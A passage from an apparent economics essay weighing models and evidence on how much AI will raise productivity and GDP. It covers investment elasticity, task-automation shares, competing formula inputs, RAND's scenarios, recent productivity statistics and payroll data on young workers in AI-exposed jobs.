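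Korinek and colleagues assume that investment responds strongly to higher returns, because investors worldwide can fund data centres and companies can build them in a year or two. If the response were a third as strong, GDP would be 21 percent higher than without AI instead of 32 percent, and average wages would be 9 percent lower instead of 10 percent higher. The scenario's growth rate therefore depends heavily on how fast companies can build, whatever AI can do.

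### Does half of cognitive work require the missing abilities?

Korinek and colleagues choose how much work AI does in their model. A critic can reply that AI could never do half of cognitive work without continual learning or general competence. The model is not evidence against this objection, because it assumes the opposite.

The support for that assumption is fairly thin. The extreme scenario's figure of 50 percent of all tasks is near the top of published ratings of what LLMs could help with. Those ratings mostly concern whether AI could halve the time a task takes, but in this scenario AI does 90 percent of its work alone, which is a much stricter standard. Korinek and colleagues note that between half and three quarters of Claude's use already looks like automation, in that people delegate a task and the model carries it out. But this classification doesn't show how much checking and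 correcting people do afterwards.

Fifty percent of all tasks equals 80 percent of the work in cognitive occupations, a group that includes nurses, doctors and schoolteachers. AI wouldn't need to affect that many tasks if people used it more often. If it could affect only 30 percent of tasks but people used it whenever those tasks came up, it would still do 30 percent of the economy's work. The scenario therefore requires AI to be able to do about half of cognitive work, and the 80 percent figure is higher only to make up for slow adoption.

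A missing ability would reduce the effect in proportion, because the formula multiplies its inputs. If AI could affect only 30 percent of tasks and every other input stayed at its extreme value, the formula would give a productivity gain of about 9 percent, nearly three times the gain in the substantial scenario. But the model makes partial automation look easier than it is. It treats each contract review as a separate item, so AI can do 60 percent of them and people the rest, and nobody spends time working out which ones AI can do. At Taobao, monitoring software and human supervisors had to do that sorting.

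Some evidence suggests that AI can already do half of the work in certain offices. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to early 2017, thinks about ten people with AI could now do most of what its staff of about 35 did then. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) writes that AI could do 95 percent of his work as a junior staffer there in the 1990s, if senior economists directed it. It couldn't do the chair's job, which is mostly meetings, briefing the president and testifying to Congress. He also thinks junior staff at the National Economic Council, who spend their time building coalitions, probably have safer jobs than more senior economists at the Council of Economic Advisers.

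Furman's view is an experienced judgement that many of his former colleagues dispute, and he hasn't tested it in a real office. The council is also an unusually favourable case. Most of its staff are temporary, so it already relies on people who have little time to learn on the job, and much of their output is documents that a senior economist can check. A hospital or a sales team would be harder. Still, if he is right, a large share of the work in some cognitive jobs doesn't require continual learning, as long as the people directing the AI have already learned the work. Many of them learned it by doing the junior tasks that AI would take over.

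### Why faster research adds little by 2030

AI's effect on research plays little part in these scenarios. Even in the extreme one, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent higher in 2030 than it would have been without AI. Patel, by contrast, expects AI to transform the economy by automating AI research.

The share of GDP spent on research doesn't depend on AI, so when AI makes the economy a third larger in the extreme scenario, research also grows by only a third. AI can't make research grow much faster than the rest of the economy, because laboratories still need physical work and equipment. Ideas also get harder to find as they accumulate. Korinek and colleagues estimate that a permanent 1 percent increase in research eventually raises the stock of ideas by only 0.35 percent. At that rate, the extreme scenario's extra research would take decades to raise the stock by about 10 percent.

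They also leave out the feedback Patel has in mind. New ideas in the model make workers more productive but don't improve AI or automate any task, so the model can only reflect AI improving itself if its inputs assume a larger gain per task. Korinek and colleagues therefore call their research effect a likely lower bound. In Jones and Tonetti's model, where ideas improve machines, better research has a much larger effect, though over 20 years rather than four. Anthropic's faster progress in 2026 is better evidence about which scenario's inputs are realistic than about the size of this research effect.

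### Acemoglu's estimate and a figure ten times larger

Different inputs to the same formula explain one of the best-known disagreements about AI and growth. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by less than 1 percent over ten years. That same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used his formula with their own inputs and got about ten times as much. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs with those of Korinek and colleagues.

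| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Share of those on which firms use it | 23% | 50% | 60% |
| Resulting share of work | 4.6% | 30% | 30% |
| Fall in cost per task | 27% | 40% | 55% |
| Productivity gain | 0.66% in ten years | 6.8% in ten years | 13.4% by 2030 |

Acemoglu and his critics differ most on the share of tasks AI can affect, which their estimates put a factor of three apart. Their estimates differ by a factor of 2.2 on the share of those tasks that firms would find profitable to automate, and by 1.5 on the saving per task. A missing ability could lower any of these numbers, but a high price for AI would also lower the profitable share. Acemoglu's figure therefore doesn't depend on AI lacking a particular ability, and someone who thinks today's AI is very capable could still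 accept it because of AI's cost.

His inputs are close to those of the modest scenario. Aghion and Bunel's are close to those of the extreme one, since both assume AI does 30 percent of all work. Their effect is much slower because they spread it over ten years and expect a smaller saving on each task.

### RAND's two worlds

Sytsma's (2025) RAND report, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, seems at first to support the necessity premise. It compares two hypothetical futures from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people work and do research. In Agent World, AI does tasks at least as well as people, and companies can run as many copies of it as their computers allow. Across thousands of possible settings, Agent World's economy grows faster than Tool World's by a mean of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6, and is more than three times as large by 2045. Tool World adds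 only about 0.2 points a year to normal growth.

Sytsma calls the direction of this result unsurprising, because in Tool World the growth of the human population limits the economy by definition. Agent World removes that limit, and its lead is larger when companies can turn computing power into workers faster. When AI makes up at least 90 percent of the research workforce, growth ends up 25 or more points higher than in Tool World, and the advantage is smaller when AI's share is lower.

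But the two worlds differ in two ways, because agents are general and also replace people. A Waymo car replaces the driver but can't do anything else, so it belongs in neither world. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario consists almost entirely of such intermediate cases, where AI replaces people on half of cognitive work and leaves the rest alone. Sytsma's comparison is therefore good evidence that replacing people matters much more than helping them, but weak evidence that replacing them requires generality.

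The effects of full generality are less disputed among people who model it. In the draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Tom Cunningham imagines machines that can do everything people can, starting with the equivalent of 100 million workers and doubling every year. Output would soon roughly double every year too, until land, energy or minerals ran short. He points out that anyone who objects that a bottleneck would remain is describing AI that isn't yet general.

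Yet many experts expect little extra growth even from very general AI. Cunningham cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey that asked experts to assume AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. They thought this would add only about 1.5 points to growth between 2025 and 2050, compared with a slow-progress scenario. Missing abilities therefore can't be the main reason for their caution.

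### Productivity and what buyers pay

American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). But quarterly rates are very noisy. The rate was 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.8 percent in the fourth. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour grew 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is about the average since late 2019, which the Bureau revised from 2.0 to 2.2 percent early in 2026. Half of that period came before ChatGPT, so AI explains little of the average.

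One exception is the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres. Output per worker there rose 13.7 percent between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, against 2.2 percent in the whole economy, according to FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector's average since 2010 was 7.7 percent. It employs only 1.8 percent of workers but accounts for roughly 7 percent of output, so growing six points faster than usual would add about 0.4 points to national growth, as much as AI adds in 2030 in the modest scenario. Some of the sector's gain may come from AI companies' own sales and not from their customers working faster.

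Those sales are a useful check, since a firm that keeps paying for AI presumably thinks it is worth at least the price. Economists at the Federal Reserve report that companies making AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, add that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Software is only about 2 percent of GDP, so AI companies' share of it is far below the trillions of dollars Patel thought humanlike AI labour would earn. But revenue can understate AI's value when competition leads firms to pass the savings on to customers, and overstate it when buyers are only experimenting.

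Spending on AI also raises GDP before AI makes anyone more productive. Carollo and colleagues find that investment in data centres has surged, and that demand for memory chips and other inputs has pushed up prices enough to raise headline inflation. The companies building the data centres don't yet know whether they will recover the money. In July 2026 Alphabet reported sharply higher revenue but negative free cash flow (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*). The extreme scenario would need such spending to grow enormously.

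### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign of an effect on employment comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They rank occupations by exposure to AI and compare employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, with employment in June 2026.

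Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and rose about 10 percent in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. It comes mainly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 6 percent in the whole sample.

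Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that young people lost ground in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, such as textbook material and written procedures, while experienced workers gained ground in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and mentoring. If AI caused these changes, it is replacing knowledge that can be learned from text but not knowledge that has to be learned on the job, much as Patel would predict. But the finding counts against the claim that AI needs continual learning before it can affect employment at all.

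The cause of the gap is uncertain. It persists when the economists exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. It is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. Call centre employment has fallen worldwide, and AI's role there is similarly uncertain.

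### Small effects or an early stage

Some economists accept the national figures that show little effect from AI. Carl Benedikt Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, prefers a productivity measure that removes the effect of running people and machines harder. By that measure, productivity grew only 0.2 percent over the year to late 2025, and he thinks the country would be lucky if AI matched the boom of the late 1990s. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD, whom 冯 also interviewed, calculated that output for a given amount of labour and machinery fell in 2026. Neither argues that AI is too weak, and Frey explicitly blames a bottleneck that AI creates.

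Furman expects more, although he thinks AI has contributed only about half a percentage point of growth in total since 2019. He told 冯 that most firms haven't started to use AI seriously, and some have lost productivity because they hired people to work out how to use it. Perhaps a tenth have found large gains. On this view, productivity can dip before it rises, and existing models would bring further gains even if they never improved. Furman's best guess is that growth in output per hour will rise from about 1.5 percent a year to 2.5 percent, which would put the effect between the modest and substantial scenarios. Carollo and colleagues also think most of the transition is still to come.

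The data so far can't distinguish between these readings, because all three scenarios imply little visible effect in 2026. With AI involved in 1.4 percent of work, the formula gives a total productivity gain of about 0.25 to 0.4 percent by mid-2026, close to Furman's estimate. Revisions to the official statistics can easily hide an effect that small. Korinek and colleagues find that nearly all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027.

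Figures on how much firms use AI will help to interpret future productivity data. If by 2029 firms are using AI on 40 percent of the tasks it can affect and productivity has still barely risen, the gain per task would have to be much smaller than trials suggest, and missing abilities would be a good explanation. If firms are still using it on about 10 percent of those tasks, slow productivity growth would be weak evidence about what AI can do.
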